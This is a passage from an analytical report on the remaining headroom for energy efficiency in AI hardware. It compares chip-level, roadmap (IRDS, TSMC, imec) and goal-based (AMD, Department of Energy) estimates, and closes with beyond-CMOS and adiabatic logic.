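The row for instructions shows how specialisation saves energy and why further savings are limited. In Dally's figures for the older process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting the numbers it needs took about 30 picojoules. An instruction that did one 16-bit multiplication and addition used 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic, so the overhead was 20 times as large. One that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. According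 to the National Academies, overhead is now below 10%, so removing it entirely would save less than a tenth of the energy used for overhead and arithmetic together.

At the workshop, Dally said most of the gains from shorter numbers and larger instructions had already been made. He expected the next gains to come from sparsity (skipping calculations with zeros) and thought smaller transistors were unlikely to help. In his slides, he forecast another 10-fold gain from sparsity, number formats and data movement together, and a further 10-fold to 100-fold from more efficient, specialised models.

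### The 95.6 TOPS/W research chip

Dally's evidence that hardware can still improve includes a 5-nanometre test chip that reaches 95.6 TOPS/W. That is 68 times the H100's 1.4 TOPS/W, but the two figures apply to very different conditions.

The test chip used 4-bit numbers, and half the values in one of its two inputs were zeros. Under similar assumptions, Nvidia rates the GB200's GPU at 20,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and 1,200 watts, or about 17 TOPS/W, which narrows the gap to less than 6-fold.

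The test also ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of the chip's range. At that voltage the chip runs at less than a tenth of its top clock speed, so a product run this way would need far more silicon to do the same work in the same time. The 95.6 TOPS/W figure comes from a single benchmarking layer. On BERT-Base, a small language model, Keller and colleagues measured 38.7 TOPS/W at the normal 0.67 volts. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, which accounts for a factor of 2.1 in the 2.5-fold drop. Dally's concluding slide nevertheless gives 95.6 TOPS/W as the figure for BERT.

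The figure almost certainly leaves out main memory as well. The test chip measures 0.153 square millimetres, about one five-thousandth of the H100's area, so a large language model would have to be stored off the chip. Reading one 4-bit number from DRAM at 5 picojoules per bit takes as much energy as 1,900 operations on the test chip at its best efficiency.

At its rated 4-bit speed, the GB200's GPU can do 1,250 operations for each 4-bit number it reads from DRAM. A rough correction that adds DRAM to the test chip at this ratio lowers the BERT figure from 38.7 to about 24 TOPS/W. This is only 1.4 times the GB200's rating, before counting links to other chips. The test chip does show that 4-bit arithmetic can use very little energy with little loss of accuracy (0.7% on BERT-Base). But it doesn't show that a complete system could be 68 times as efficient as an H100, or even 6 times as efficient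 as a GB200. The National Academies' proceedings nevertheless cite the test chip for the statement that next-generation technology "will provide 100 TeraOPS/W".

### Gains from better programs

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) looked for gains in software, algorithms and hardware architecture rather than in transistors. Their main example is a short Python program that multiplies two matrices, an operation central to most AI models. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, rewriting the program in C made it 47 times as fast. Using all the processor's cores and its special instructions brought the total speedup to 62,806-fold.

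Schardl (2023), who co-wrote the paper, went through a similar experiment step by step in an MIT lecture, using matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The Python version took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours. Rewriting it in C cut the time to 1,156 seconds, reordering the loops cut it to 178, and compiler optimisation cut it to 55. Using all the cores brought it to 3.0 seconds, dividing the matrices into blocks brought it to 1.3, and special instructions brought it to 0.39. The final version was 53,292 times as fast as the first.

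Every version does essentially the same multiplications and additions. Changing the loops and dividing the matrices into blocks together gave a 15-fold gain, solely because the program found more of its numbers in fast memory close to the processor and so moved less data.

The 62,806-fold speedup reflects how slow the first program was and is not a measure of headroom. The hardware stayed the same, and energy use would have fallen by less than running time because a processor draws more power when all its cores are busy. AI software is much better optimized to begin with because it already relies on carefully tuned libraries. In his 2023 slides, Dally credits software with speeding up training on the A100 by up to 2.5-fold over about two and a half years. The abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, by Leiserson and colleagues, describes the gains it expects as "opportunistic, uneven,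 and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

### The 1,000-fold target for 2035

*AI+HW 2035*, the March 2026 vision paper, combines hardware, software and models. Its 30 authors work at universities and at companies including Nvidia, Google and AMD. They split the 1,000-fold gain they want in AI training and inference into three factors:

10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (silicon use and advances) × 5 (whole systems) = 1,000

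They have high confidence in a 100-fold gain within five years and moderate confidence in a 1,000-fold gain within six to ten years. The passage that sets out the three factors does not derive them.

The 10-fold gain from models has the best historical support. The National Academies cite Dally's estimate that AI software became more than 1,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024, so another 10-fold in a decade would be a sharp slowdown. *AI+HW 2035* also suggests that models 10 to 100 times smaller could match large ones in selected fields. In an example from Dally's 2024 slides, Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Minitron on 0.4 trillion tokens, and it scored higher on general knowledge, reasoning and coding than a Llama 3 model that Meta trained on 15 trillion. But Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and training it to imitate the original. The comparison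 excludes the energy that went into the larger model, so the 37-fold saving in training data also depends on where the system boundary is drawn.

Memory integration supports part of the other two factors. *AI+HW 2035* recommends stacking memory on top of the arithmetic circuits, or computing inside the memory itself, to shorten the distance data travels. If stacking cut the energy of reading a bit from 5 picojoules to the 0.6 that Ho and colleagues give for crossing a chip, memory access would become about 8 times as efficient. On an H100 running at full speed, that would raise the whole chip's efficiency only 1.2-fold, because memory takes 19% of the power. The gain would be much closer to 8-fold when a model serves few users and memory takes most of the power. Stacked chips are also hard to cool and to manufacture without defects, according to the paper.

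Much of the rest would come from using chips more fully. *AI+HW 2035* reports that real systems often run at 5% to 20% of their capacity and sets a goal of at least 60%. Reaching 60% would get 3 to 12 times as much work from the same chips. The energy saving would be smaller, because an idle chip draws some power but less than a busy one.

The remaining silicon gain looks achievable on past trends. At 40% a year, chips improve 29-fold in ten years, more than the 20-fold the paper assigns to silicon. The five-year forecast is harder to meet, because the same trend gives only 5.4-fold by then, and models, systems and better use of chips would have to supply the other 19-fold.

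### Why the studies reach such different figures

The studies differ mainly in what they allow to change. Fuchs and Wentzlaff kept the task fixed, so a better chip could only do the same job with less energy. Leiserson and colleagues kept the task and the machine fixed but changed the program. Dally's larger forecast and *AI+HW 2035* allow a different model to do the job, which can remove most of the arithmetic and data movement.

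| Estimate | What may change | Further gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff, graphics | Chip | 1.4–1.7-fold |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff, neural networks | Chip | 2.7–3.5-fold |
| Dally, hardware only | Chip and number formats | 10-fold |
| *AI+HW 2035*, without the model gains | Chip, system and how busy it is | 100-fold |
| Dally, hardware and models | Chip and model | 100–1,000-fold |
| *AI+HW 2035*, in full | Everything | 1,000-fold |

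Some of the remaining gap between the hardware figures comes from idle chips. If better use of chips accounts for 3-fold to 12-fold of the 100-fold in *AI+HW 2035*, better hardware must supply about 8-fold to 33-fold, a range that includes Dally's 10-fold. Neither forecast comes with a detailed derivation, so their agreement is only modest evidence.

AI doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. Multiplying matrices is a fixed task, like Bitcoin's calculation, which supports the idea of an accelerator wall. But developers keep changing the size of the matrices, the number of bits and the share of zeros, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method would miss the resulting gains. Hardware gains often depend on such changes. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* points out that once a specialised chip makes arithmetic very efficient, memory becomes the limit, and programmers have to rework the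 application to make it any faster. Skipping zeros also depends on developers' changes. Dally counts it as a hardware gain, but the chip can skip many more zeros if developers first retrain the model to contain more of them.

Forecasters who count software separately have to avoid counting it again in their hardware figure. Forethought, for example, adds its software and chip gains together. If it replaced its chip figure with the 1,000-fold gain from *AI+HW 2035*, it would count the 10-fold gain from better models twice.

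## Industry and government roadmaps

Ho and colleagues took their gate spacing and voltage for future chips from the semiconductor industry's own roadmap, which forecasts that transistors will become about twice as energy-efficient over roughly fifteen years. AMD aims for a 20-fold gain in energy efficiency in six years, and the Department of Energy aims for a 1,000-fold gain in twenty. Applied Materials, Arm, IBM, Micron, Microsoft and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research consortium, all had staff working on the roadmap and also signed the Department's pledge.

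### Who writes the IRDS

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a set of 15-year predictions about chips and the technology for making them. According to the IRDS website, the US semiconductor industry decided in 1991 to write the first version. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States wrote its successor from 1998 to 2015, and the engineering society IEEE has sponsored the project since 2016. The latest version is a 2025 update.

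The IRDS chapter relevant to headroom is *More Moore*, which covers ordinary digital chips. (A separate chapter surveys devices beyond CMOS.) According to IRDS (2024), *More Moore* gives the "physical, electrical, and reliability requirements" for chips to keep improving in power, speed, area and cost. So its tables are partly forecasts and partly lists of conditions for that improvement.

More than 70 people worked on the 2020 chapter, under Mustafa Badaroglu, then of Huawei. IBM and TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, had five members each. Others came from Samsung, Micron, makers of chip-making equipment, government laboratories and universities.

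### The forecast for transistors

IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) contains both a target and a forecast for the energy that a circuit uses each time it switches. The target is for each new generation of manufacturing, arriving every two or three years, to cut this energy by more than 30% at a given speed. The forecast is a cut of about 11% per generation. Between 2020 and 2034 the team expected six generations, which means five steps from the first to the last:

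1 ÷ 0.89^5 = 1.8-fold in 14 years, or about 4% a year

Meeting the 30% target at each of the five steps would have given a 6-fold gain. Counting six steps raises the forecast to 2.0-fold, but five fits the rest of the chapter better because the team assumed that computing throughput would rise 1.7-fold per generation and 14-fold overall, and five generations of 1.7-fold growth give 14.2-fold.

*Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank and Lewis, 2022) uses a similar figure from the 2022 edition, about 2-fold over the 15 years to 2037. Frank and Lewis both work at Sandia, and their slides argue for reversible computing, so a bleak forecast for conventional chips helps their case. But the 2020 chapter, which was not written to argue for reversible computing, gives nearly the same number.

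The figure is low because both parts of C × V² have almost stopped falling. The supply voltages and gate lengths in the next table are IRDS values reproduced in *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025). The last two rows are calculated from that paper's figures for gate width, gate length, gate insulator thickness and voltage. They cover only the charge that turns the transistor on, and exclude wires and stray capacitance.

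| | 2025 | 2031 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the generation | 2 nm | 1 nm | 0.5 nm |
| Gate length | 14 nm | 12 nm | 12 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.65 V | 0.6 V | 0.6 V |
| Energy to turn on a high-power transistor (2025 = 1) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Energy to turn on a high-density transistor (2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 0.64 |

Over 12 years, the gain is 1.4-fold for high-power transistors and 1.55-fold for high-density ones. The high-density transistor gains nothing before 2031 because its gate gets wider, which cancels the savings from lower voltage. The generation names no longer describe any dimension of the device.

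Supply voltage is hard to lower because a transistor needs part of it to limit leakage when off and the rest to run fast when on. The high-density transistor of 2025 needs 67 millivolts for every tenfold cut in current, close to the minimum of about 60 for any ordinary transistor at room temperature. The 2025 transistor starts to conduct properly at a threshold of 0.28 volts, so its current at zero volts is about 15,000 times smaller than at the threshold. The remaining 0.37 volts pushes current through the transistor once it is on, and cutting that makes the chip slower. The IRDS states that after 2026 "no solutions are left" for reducing power except devices that switch off more sharply than ordinary transistors can, and that most candidates perform worse than CMOS at normal voltages.

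Capacitance is hard to reduce for more varied reasons. The gate, the contacts beside it and the spacers between them store charge, and this stray capacitance is already larger than that of the channel, the part that does the switching. It matters more as the parts move closer together. Wires have had roughly the same capacitance per centimetre since 2007. Better insulators exist, but porous ones are weak and tend to peel away or crack during manufacturing, so the team suggested leaving air gaps between wires instead. Most of the 11% gain comes from building each logic cell with fewer, taller fins, which makes the cell smaller and the wires shorter.

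In the 2020 chapter, the distance between neighbouring gates also stops shrinking at 38 nanometres, made up of 12 for the gate, about 14 for the metal contact and 12 for the two spacers combined. The team saw no room for further shrinking in two dimensions after 2031 and expected manufacturers to stack transistors instead.

### More transistors than the chip can cool

Density improves much faster than energy efficiency in this forecast. The area needed for a given function falls by 28% per generation, or about 5-fold over five generations. If transistors become five times as dense and the energy per switch falls only 1.8-fold, a chip at the same clock speed produces nearly three times as much heat per square millimetre.

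The IRDS limits heat by slowing the clock. A processor that could run at 2.9 GHz in 2034 would average only 0.8 GHz if it had to stay within today's heat per unit of area. Throughput would then rise 3.8-fold over the 14 years to 2034 instead of 14-fold. Since the chapter holds the chip's area fixed at 80 square millimetres, the whole chip would also do 3.8 times as much computing for the same power. That is about twice the efficiency gain per switch, and the difference may come from how the chip shares its power between processor cores and everything else.

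Density, which the industry has traditionally cared about most, keeps improving, but energy hardly does, so the same roadmap can look healthy to one reader and dismal to another. New Electronics reported that silicon scaling was in "decent health" by the latest IRDS projections, while Frank and Lewis called the outlook "not very good".

Frank and Lewis also used the 2022 chapter to estimate how close transistors will come to their physical limit. By 2037, turning on one sheet of a transistor's channel will take about 14 electrons, or about 3 at low voltage. A logic cell running at low voltage will store only about 50 kT on its gates. A reliable switch needs roughly 60 kT by the simple error formula, so there will be almost no room left to reduce the gates' energy, but still plenty to reduce the energy used by the wires and stray capacitance around them.

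The roadmap's 2-fold estimate is much lower than the 11-fold estimate that Ho and colleagues' model gives when its wires and voltages follow the same roadmap. Their model also assumes that future chips will use far fewer switches per operation than the H100 does. The roadmap forecasts a standard circuit with a fixed design, so it cannot include that gain.

### What TSMC and imec expect

TSMC's own figures for its newest process are better than the IRDS average. Semiconductor Digest reported a TSMC conference paper that compared N2, the company's 2-nanometre process, with N3E, a version of its previous 3-nanometre process. N2 uses 24% less power at low voltage and 35% less at high voltage, which makes the logic 1.3 to 1.5 times as efficient in one generation. Customers can instead use the improvement to run chips 14% to 15% faster at the same power.

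So N2 roughly meets the IRDS target of 30% and far exceeds the IRDS forecast of 11%. This is a little surprising because Geoffrey Yeap, who presented N2, was a member of the 2020 roadmap team. One explanation is that TSMC compared selected high-density logic cells, while the IRDS team modelled a path through a chip, including the wires between cells. N2 also introduces nanosheets, a new transistor shape in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Such a change comes perhaps once a decade, and an average over six generations includes those with smaller gains.

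If each of five future process steps matched N2's efficiency gain, logic would become 4 to 9 times as efficient. This is about the most optimistic device forecast that the manufacturers' figures support.

On-chip memory is shrinking more slowly than logic. According to the forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, memory cells in N3E are the same size as in the preceding 5-nanometre process, and TSMC promises a density gain of just under 20% for N2. Because this memory takes up a good deal of an AI chip's area, the percentage saved on logic cells overstates the saving for the whole chip.

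TSMC also emphasises low voltage. Yeap said that N2 does especially well below 0.6 volts, as Lammers reported, which is already lower than the nominal voltage the IRDS lists for 2037. The IRDS figure is for chips that have to run fast, and designers can go lower if they accept a slower clock and spread the work over more silicon. Going from 0.65 to 0.5 volts cuts switching energy by about 40%. A roadmap at nominal voltage leaves out this efficiency gain, which is available to buyers whose data centres are short of electricity but who can afford more chips.

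Beyond N2, the clearest public plan comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing processes with the chip companies. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, nanosheets last until the A10 generation (10 ångströms, or 1 nanometre, again only a name). From A7 onwards, manufacturers stack the two opposite types of CMOS transistor on top of each other, a design called a CFET. Tom's Hardware reported that imec's 2026 roadmap keeps the distance between gates at 42 nanometres from A10 through A5. This distance is wider than the 38 nanometres at which the IRDS expected shrinking to stop, and only an eighth less than the 48 nanometres of the most advanced chips in 2023.

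Stacking puts more transistors into each square millimetre and shortens some of the wires between them. But each transistor still has to charge its gate and its share of the wiring, so the energy saving is smaller than the density gain. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack.

### The roadmap's record

Ho and colleagues criticise IRDS estimates for lacking clearly explained methods or uncertainty ranges, which makes them hard to challenge or improve. Their example is a 2005 forecast that put the maximum efficiency of that year's technology at around 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Because the forecast had no uncertainty range, we can't tell whether it was good by comparing it with later GPUs.

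The complaint about methods is only partly fair to the 2020 IRDS chapter. The chapter describes its circuit model, in which an inverter (the simplest logic gate) drives a wire that branches to three more inverters. It also gives the formula for the delay and names the open-source transistor model from MIT that it recommends for such calculations. A competent engineer could reproduce the general approach. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, since the chapter gives no range for the 11%. It does say that other combinations of values might reach the same targets, so its table in effect shows one scenario among several.

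The forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In the early 2000s, the predecessor of the IRDS predicted that leakage would make up most of a processor's power by the end of that decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found leakage made up less than 2%. By then, manufacturers had begun to change the shape of transistors so that they leaked far less, which is the kind of response roadmaps are meant to prompt.

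The projected end of transistor shrinking has also moved. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* covered the first IRDS white papers, which projected that ordinary scaling would last until 2024, after which there would be "no room for contact placement". The 2020 chapter repeats that phrase and much of the surrounding paragraph but gives the date as 2031. By then the expected minimum distance between gates had risen from 24 nanometres to 38, so shrinking was expected to last longer but stop at a larger size.

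More recent editions delay the dates again. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, which used AI to help scan the documents, compares the roadmap its author had cited in 2021 with a newer one. The older roadmap projected wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres for 2028. The newer one projects them for 2033, and 7 nanometres for 2034.

The post quotes the IRDS team's explanation: "Pitch scaling may be slowing down due to DTCO innovations and advanced packaging." DTCO (design-technology co-optimisation) means adjusting circuit layout and the manufacturing process together. One example is moving the wires that carry power to the back of the chip, which makes each logic cell smaller without shrinking any of its parts. On this view, manufacturers postponed the hard step of shrinking the pitch because they had found easier ones. The post does not settle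 whether this is right or whether the industry has hit a plateau, and the evidence so far is compatible with both.

For energy, the slipped dates matter less than an error in the average reduction of 11% per generation would. Being two generations late reduces the gain by a factor of about 1.3. If the true average were 24%, the lower of TSMC's two figures for N2, the 14-year gain would be 3.9-fold instead of 1.8-fold.

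### AMD's 20-fold goal

AMD aims to make a whole rack for AI training and inference 20 times as energy-efficient by 2030 as its own racks were in 2024, a gain of about 65% a year. Its performance measure combines arithmetic speed with the bandwidth of memory and of the links between chips, so a rack's measured efficiency can improve even if each arithmetic operation uses as much energy as before.

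AMD's goal is for about two of its racks in 2030 to do a typical AI training job that took 570 racks in 2024, using a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would therefore do about 285 times the work of an old one and draw about 14 times the power. Only the 20-fold drop in electricity use counts as efficiency. The rest of the reduction in racks comes from packing more hardware and electricity into each one. AMD also promises a 28-fold cut in carbon emissions. The extra factor of 1.4 presumably comes from cleaner electricity, since the company drew on scenarios from the International Energy Agency.

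AMD reports a 4-fold efficiency gain by mid-2026, based on measurements of finished products and on modelled estimates where final data did not yet exist. If the figure is accurate, efficiency has doubled every year since 2024, and the remaining 5-fold gain requires improvement of 50% a year until 2030.

AMD adds that 4-fold is more than double what the historical trend would have given by the same point. The trend must therefore have been below 2-fold in two years, or at most 41% a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's 40% for leading chips. If it continued to 2030, it would give no more than 8-fold. To reach 20-fold, AMD has to beat the industry trend by a factor of at least 2.5 over six years, and by its own count it has already achieved a factor of two of that.

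AMD has set goals like this before, with different starting points and boundaries. Kaarsberg and Shankar report that it had a goal of a 30-fold improvement by 2025 for its chips and, after signing the Department of Energy's pledge, raised it to 100-fold by 2027. If both counted from the same start, the new goal required another 3.3-fold improvement in two years. The 20-fold goal for 2030 does not necessarily mean that AMD has become less ambitious, because it starts later, from better hardware, and covers the whole rack.

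### The Department of Energy's 1,000-fold goal

The US Department of Energy launched EES2 in 2022 with the goal of doubling energy efficiency every two years, which is a gain of 41% a year. Epoch AI measured a gain of 40% a year for leading AI chips, which would compound to 840-fold over twenty years, compared with about 1,000-fold under the goal. To meet the goal, the industry would have to sustain roughly the recent pace of AI chips for much longer and across all computing.

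Kaarsberg and Shankar explain the urgency with a forecast from the SRC. By 2010, global energy use for computing had begun to double every three years, and it would rise 100-fold if that continued for two decades.

Their roadmap covers what they call the compute stack, meaning everything from materials and transistors through circuits and packaging to algorithms and software. They divide the work by the kind of energy each part would save:

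- In the near term, designers lower the energy per instruction, mainly by matching chips to the tasks they run. GPUs are the model for this.
- In the middle term, new devices lower the energy per bit. One candidate is the tunnel transistor, which could switch at a lower voltage.
- In the long term, engineers design hardware and software together to lower the energy of a whole application, for example with algorithms that do not need high precision.

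The roadmap describes possible gains from 55 technologies, some of them 10, 100 or 1,000 times as efficient as what they would replace. Kaarsberg and Shankar say that no single technology would reach the goal alone. The factors also should not be multiplied together, because each applies to one part of a computer and the technologies compete or overlap. Better memory, for example, can save only the part of a chip's power that memory uses. Reaching the goal requires gains in nearly every part at once, which is why the roadmap emphasizes designing the layers together.

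Kaarsberg and Shankar present the efficiencies of the 55 technologies as targets for others to beat, and compare the exercise to President Kennedy's moonshot. The roadmap sets a goal, not a forecast, so missing 1,000-fold by 2042 would not prove it wrong. Progress should in principle be possible to check. The partners intended to assess it every two years and planned a facility to test how efficiently different AI chips run demanding software.

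The programme has grown since the 2024 draft, when about 65 organisations had signed its pledge. The organisers scheduled the release of a computing roadmap's executive summary for September 22, 2026, at an event where Stanford University was to become the hundredth signer (SLAC, *EES2 4th Anniversary & Pledge Signing*). SLAC's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) Initiative* advertised the same day as a "Roadmap to the Next 1000X of Compute Efficiency". Doubling every two years since 2022 should already have produced a 4-fold gain. If the next 1,000-fold counts from 2026, the goal has therefore become four times as demanding. If it still counts from 2022, the slogan is out of date, because only 250-fold should remain.

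### How 2-fold and 1,000-fold fit together

The rates make the comparison easier than the totals do, because the periods run from one generation of chips to twenty years.

| Source | What becomes more efficient | Period | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDS, forecast | Each switch | 2020–2034 | 1.8-fold | 4% |
| Frank and Lewis, from the 2022 IRDS | Each switch | 2022–2037 | About 2-fold | 5% |
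| IRDS, target | Each switch | 2020–2034 | 6-fold | 14% |
| TSMC, N3E to N2 | Selected logic cells | About 2 years | 1.3–1.5-fold | 15–24% |
| EES2, goal | All of computing, including software | 2022–2042 | 1,000-fold | 41% |
| AMD, goal | A rack | 2024–2030 | 20-fold | 65% |

The forecasts at the top assume that the circuit stays fixed and only the manufacturing improves, while the goals at the bottom allow almost anything to change. If transistors improve at the IRDS rate for twenty years, they will contribute a factor of about 2.3 toward the EES2 goal, and the other layers will have to contribute a factor of more than 400.

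AMD's goal splits in a similar way. Two or three generations at 11% each would contribute 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold by 2030, and three generations as good as N2 would contribute 2.3-fold to 3.6-fold. Chip design, memory, links between chips, number formats and software would then have to provide the remaining 5-fold to 16-fold.

Recent history shows that such a split is possible. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* estimates, using an AI model, that 16-bit and 8-bit operations per joule rose about 2.9-fold in the four years after late 2021. The IRDS rate would give a 1.2-fold increase over four years. Dally attributes a 3-fold gain in the speed of Nvidia's hardware from 2012 to 2024 to newer manufacturing and about 1,600-fold to everything else.

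But much of that 1,600-fold gain can't be repeated, because 400-fold of it came from shorter numbers and larger instructions, which have little room left to improve. This makes any 1,000-fold goal for hardware harder to reach, since the device roadmap leaves nearly all the improvement to design, and designers have mostly used up their two largest sources. The EES2 goal avoids this problem by including algorithms and software, which have no known limit to improvement. AMD's goal is more vulnerable because it covers a physical rack and runs for only six years, though shorter numbers and better memory may well be enough to reach it in that time.

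A new kind of switch that worked at a tenth of a volt would overturn the transistor forecast, and the IRDS expected the first uses of such devices around 2028, for special low-power jobs. Without one, it is hard to imagine the forecast being wrong by enough to close the gap. Even if every generation met the 30% target, transistors would contribute about a 13-fold improvement over twenty years, and the other layers would still need to provide almost 80-fold.

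### What each author stands to gain

IRDS members come from competing companies, so they are unlikely to reveal their employers' unpublished plans. That probably biases the forecasts towards what is already widely known, and so towards caution. There is also an incentive to list problems, because the roadmap exists partly to coordinate research, and the IEEE (2023) announced that the roadmap was influencing the laws and programmes that fund chip-making in Europe, Japan and the United States. A forecast that ordinary transistors are running out of improvements is a good argument for funding research into new ones. The physics of voltage suggests the same thing, though, so the incentive may not have distorted the forecast.

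TSMC sells manufacturing and chose which cells to compare and at which voltages, but its customers measure the finished chips and would soon notice a figure far from the truth. imec develops the stacked transistors in its own roadmap and has a clear interest in the industry adopting them on schedule. It openly acknowledges doubts about how many generations the design will last, calling them "an industry concern".

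AMD chose the baseline, method and representative workload for its goal of raising rack energy efficiency 20-fold between 2024 and 2030, and it reports its own progress. The goal also helps AMD sell racks to customers who cannot get enough electricity. Buyers can check AMD's claims by comparing its 2030 racks with its 2024 racks and with Nvidia's. Efficiency on their own models may rise by more or less than 20-fold, depending on how closely their workloads resemble the one AMD chose.

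The Department of Energy wanted its roadmap to set an ambitious numerical goal. Kaarsberg and Shankar write that the roadmap should motivate developers and counter "grim forecasts" about the energy use of computing, which a modest goal would not have done. Many contributors to the roadmap also work on the technologies it covers. Seven came from Nantero, which develops carbon nanotube memory, and others came from start-ups working on nanotube transistors. They know these devices better than outsiders do, but they also have the most to gain from optimistic estimates.

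## How technologies beyond CMOS are credited

Many contributors to the Department of Energy's roadmap work on devices that no AI company yet buys in quantity. Estimators use three different rules to decide how much of the promised gain from such devices to count as headroom.

### Three rules for counting new technology

Ho and colleagues give beyond-CMOS technology no credit. They sort technologies roughly by IRDS chapter, counting those in *More Moore* towards their ceiling and excluding those in *Beyond CMOS*. The most important exclusion is adiabatic logic, which they considered very hard to build in digital CMOS and thought safe to leave out unless chip design changes fundamentally.

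Forethought gives technologies beyond CMOS full credit, counting all efficiency gains up to the Landauer limit regardless of which device achieves them. It adds that reversible computing could go beyond that limit.

Kaarsberg and Shankar offer a menu of separate 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold gains, with no combined total.

The next table keeps one baseline, Forethought's 10^13 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers, and changes only the rule.

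| Rule | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Headroom | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit beyond CMOS | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120-fold | 2.1 |
| Full credit up to the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000-fold | 6.5 |
| Full credit past the Landauer limit | 8 × 10^22 | 8,000,000,000-fold | 9.9 |

The last row uses the most extreme design in the *Beyond CMOS* chapter of IRDS (2023), a mechanical computer whose molecular parts turn on bearings made of single atomic bonds. Its designers calculate that it would lose about 4 × 10^-26 joules per operation, roughly 74,000 times less than the Landauer limit. If an 8-bit multiplication took 320 such operations, one joule would be enough for 8 × 10^22 multiplications. Nobody knows how to manufacture the parts. Every row uses the same present chip, so the difference of almost eight orders of magnitude between rows comes entirely from the crediting rule.

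### How researchers benchmark new devices

A fair comparison of switches must account for both energy and speed, because almost any switch can save energy by running more slowly. Around 2010, researchers in the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, an American programme looking for a successor to the transistor, benchmarked candidate devices, but different teams made widely different assumptions.

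In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013), Nikonov and Young of Intel used one set of formulas to compare 13 candidate devices and two versions of CMOS. For each device, they calculated the area, delay and energy of three circuits: an inverter driving four others, a two-input logic gate, and an adder for 32-bit numbers. They published every equation and their code. They deliberately kept the formulas simple and warned against expecting accuracy better than a factor of two.

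The table shows the adder for six of the devices. The last column compares how many additions a square centimetre of chip could do per second while staying under 10 watts.

| Device | Energy per addition (femtojoules) | Delay (picoseconds) | Additions per second at 10 W/cm² (CMOS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance CMOS | 2.48 | 84 | 1 |
| Tunnel transistor, two materials | 0.59 | 138 | 2.1 |
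| Tunnel transistor, graphene ribbon | 0.23 | 331 | 0.9 |
| Tunnel transistor, one material | 0.15 | 1,378 | 0.2 |
| Spin-wave device | 0.26 | 12,084 | 1.0 |
| Magnetic domain-wall device | 50 | 112,820 | 0.03 |

In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it, so a smaller voltage can switch the transistor. The device with the largest energy saving, about 17-fold, is 16 times slower than CMOS. Only the tunnel transistor made of two materials beats CMOS under the power limit, and only by a factor of two.

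Even these figures are generous, because Nikonov and Young assumed that every device would work as intended. One device, the BisFET, relies on electrons in two sheets of graphene pairing up into a single collective state. The original proposal predicted that this state would persist above room temperature, but later calculations put the limit far below 1 kelvin. The method is harsh in other ways, because it gives no credit to magnetic devices for keeping their state when the power is off and excludes analogue computing.

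The IRDS chapter reports later benchmarks from the same programme that compare devices with CMOS as projected for the 5-nanometre generation. Tunnel transistors kept a limited advantage in energy multiplied by delay. Most other devices did worse than CMOS in energy, delay or both, and the energy savings that Nikonov and Young had calculated for some magnetic devices largely disappeared. Magnetic devices came much closer to CMOS in a small neural network, because a single magnet can act as a neuron. The chapter concludes that nobody has identified a device that competes with the CMOS transistor, and estimates that a specialised non-CMOS chip would have to perform about ten times better than its CMOS equivalent to be worth adopting.

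This evidence supports a credit of perhaps 2-fold to 4-fold for replacing the transistor with another switch and changing nothing else. Larger credits depend on machines that compute differently.

### Recovering charge with reversible logic

An ordinary gate connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and loses ½CV² as heat each time it switches. An adiabatic gate raises the voltage gradually, so that the supply is never far ahead of the wire and little voltage drops across the resistance in between. The loss is then

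Energy lost = ½CV² × 2RC/t

where R is the resistance of the charging path and t is the time the ramp takes. Doubling t halves the loss. When the voltage comes back down, a resonator, an electrical circuit that swings like a pendulum, takes back the charge and uses it for the next ramp. The logic has to be reversible as well, because the circuit can only lower a wire's voltage gently if it still holds the information about whether that wire was at 1 or 0.

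Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, calculated how much energy adiabatic logic could save with the transistors the IRDS projects. At the end of the roadmap, a conventional logic gate uses about 240 attojoules per switch (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). An adiabatic gate running at 0.245 volts would use about 0.1 attojoules, or 2,400 times less. Lowering the voltage accounts for a factor of 6, which conventional logic could also gain, and recovering charge accounts for the remaining factor of 400. If each kind of logic runs at its own best voltage, the adiabatic gate's advantage is about 100-fold.

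These gains apply to chips that give off very little heat per unit area. An adiabatic circuit loses more energy per switch the faster it runs, so its power rises with the square of its speed, while a conventional circuit's power rises in proportion to its speed. Quadrupling the power of both therefore halves the adiabatic circuit's speed advantage. At standard voltages, Frank and Edwards found an advantage of up to 21-fold, at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. The same scaling leaves no advantage at the H100's power density of about 86 watts per square centimetre. Stacking many layers of logic would bring back some of the advantage, because each layer would get only a small share of the power.

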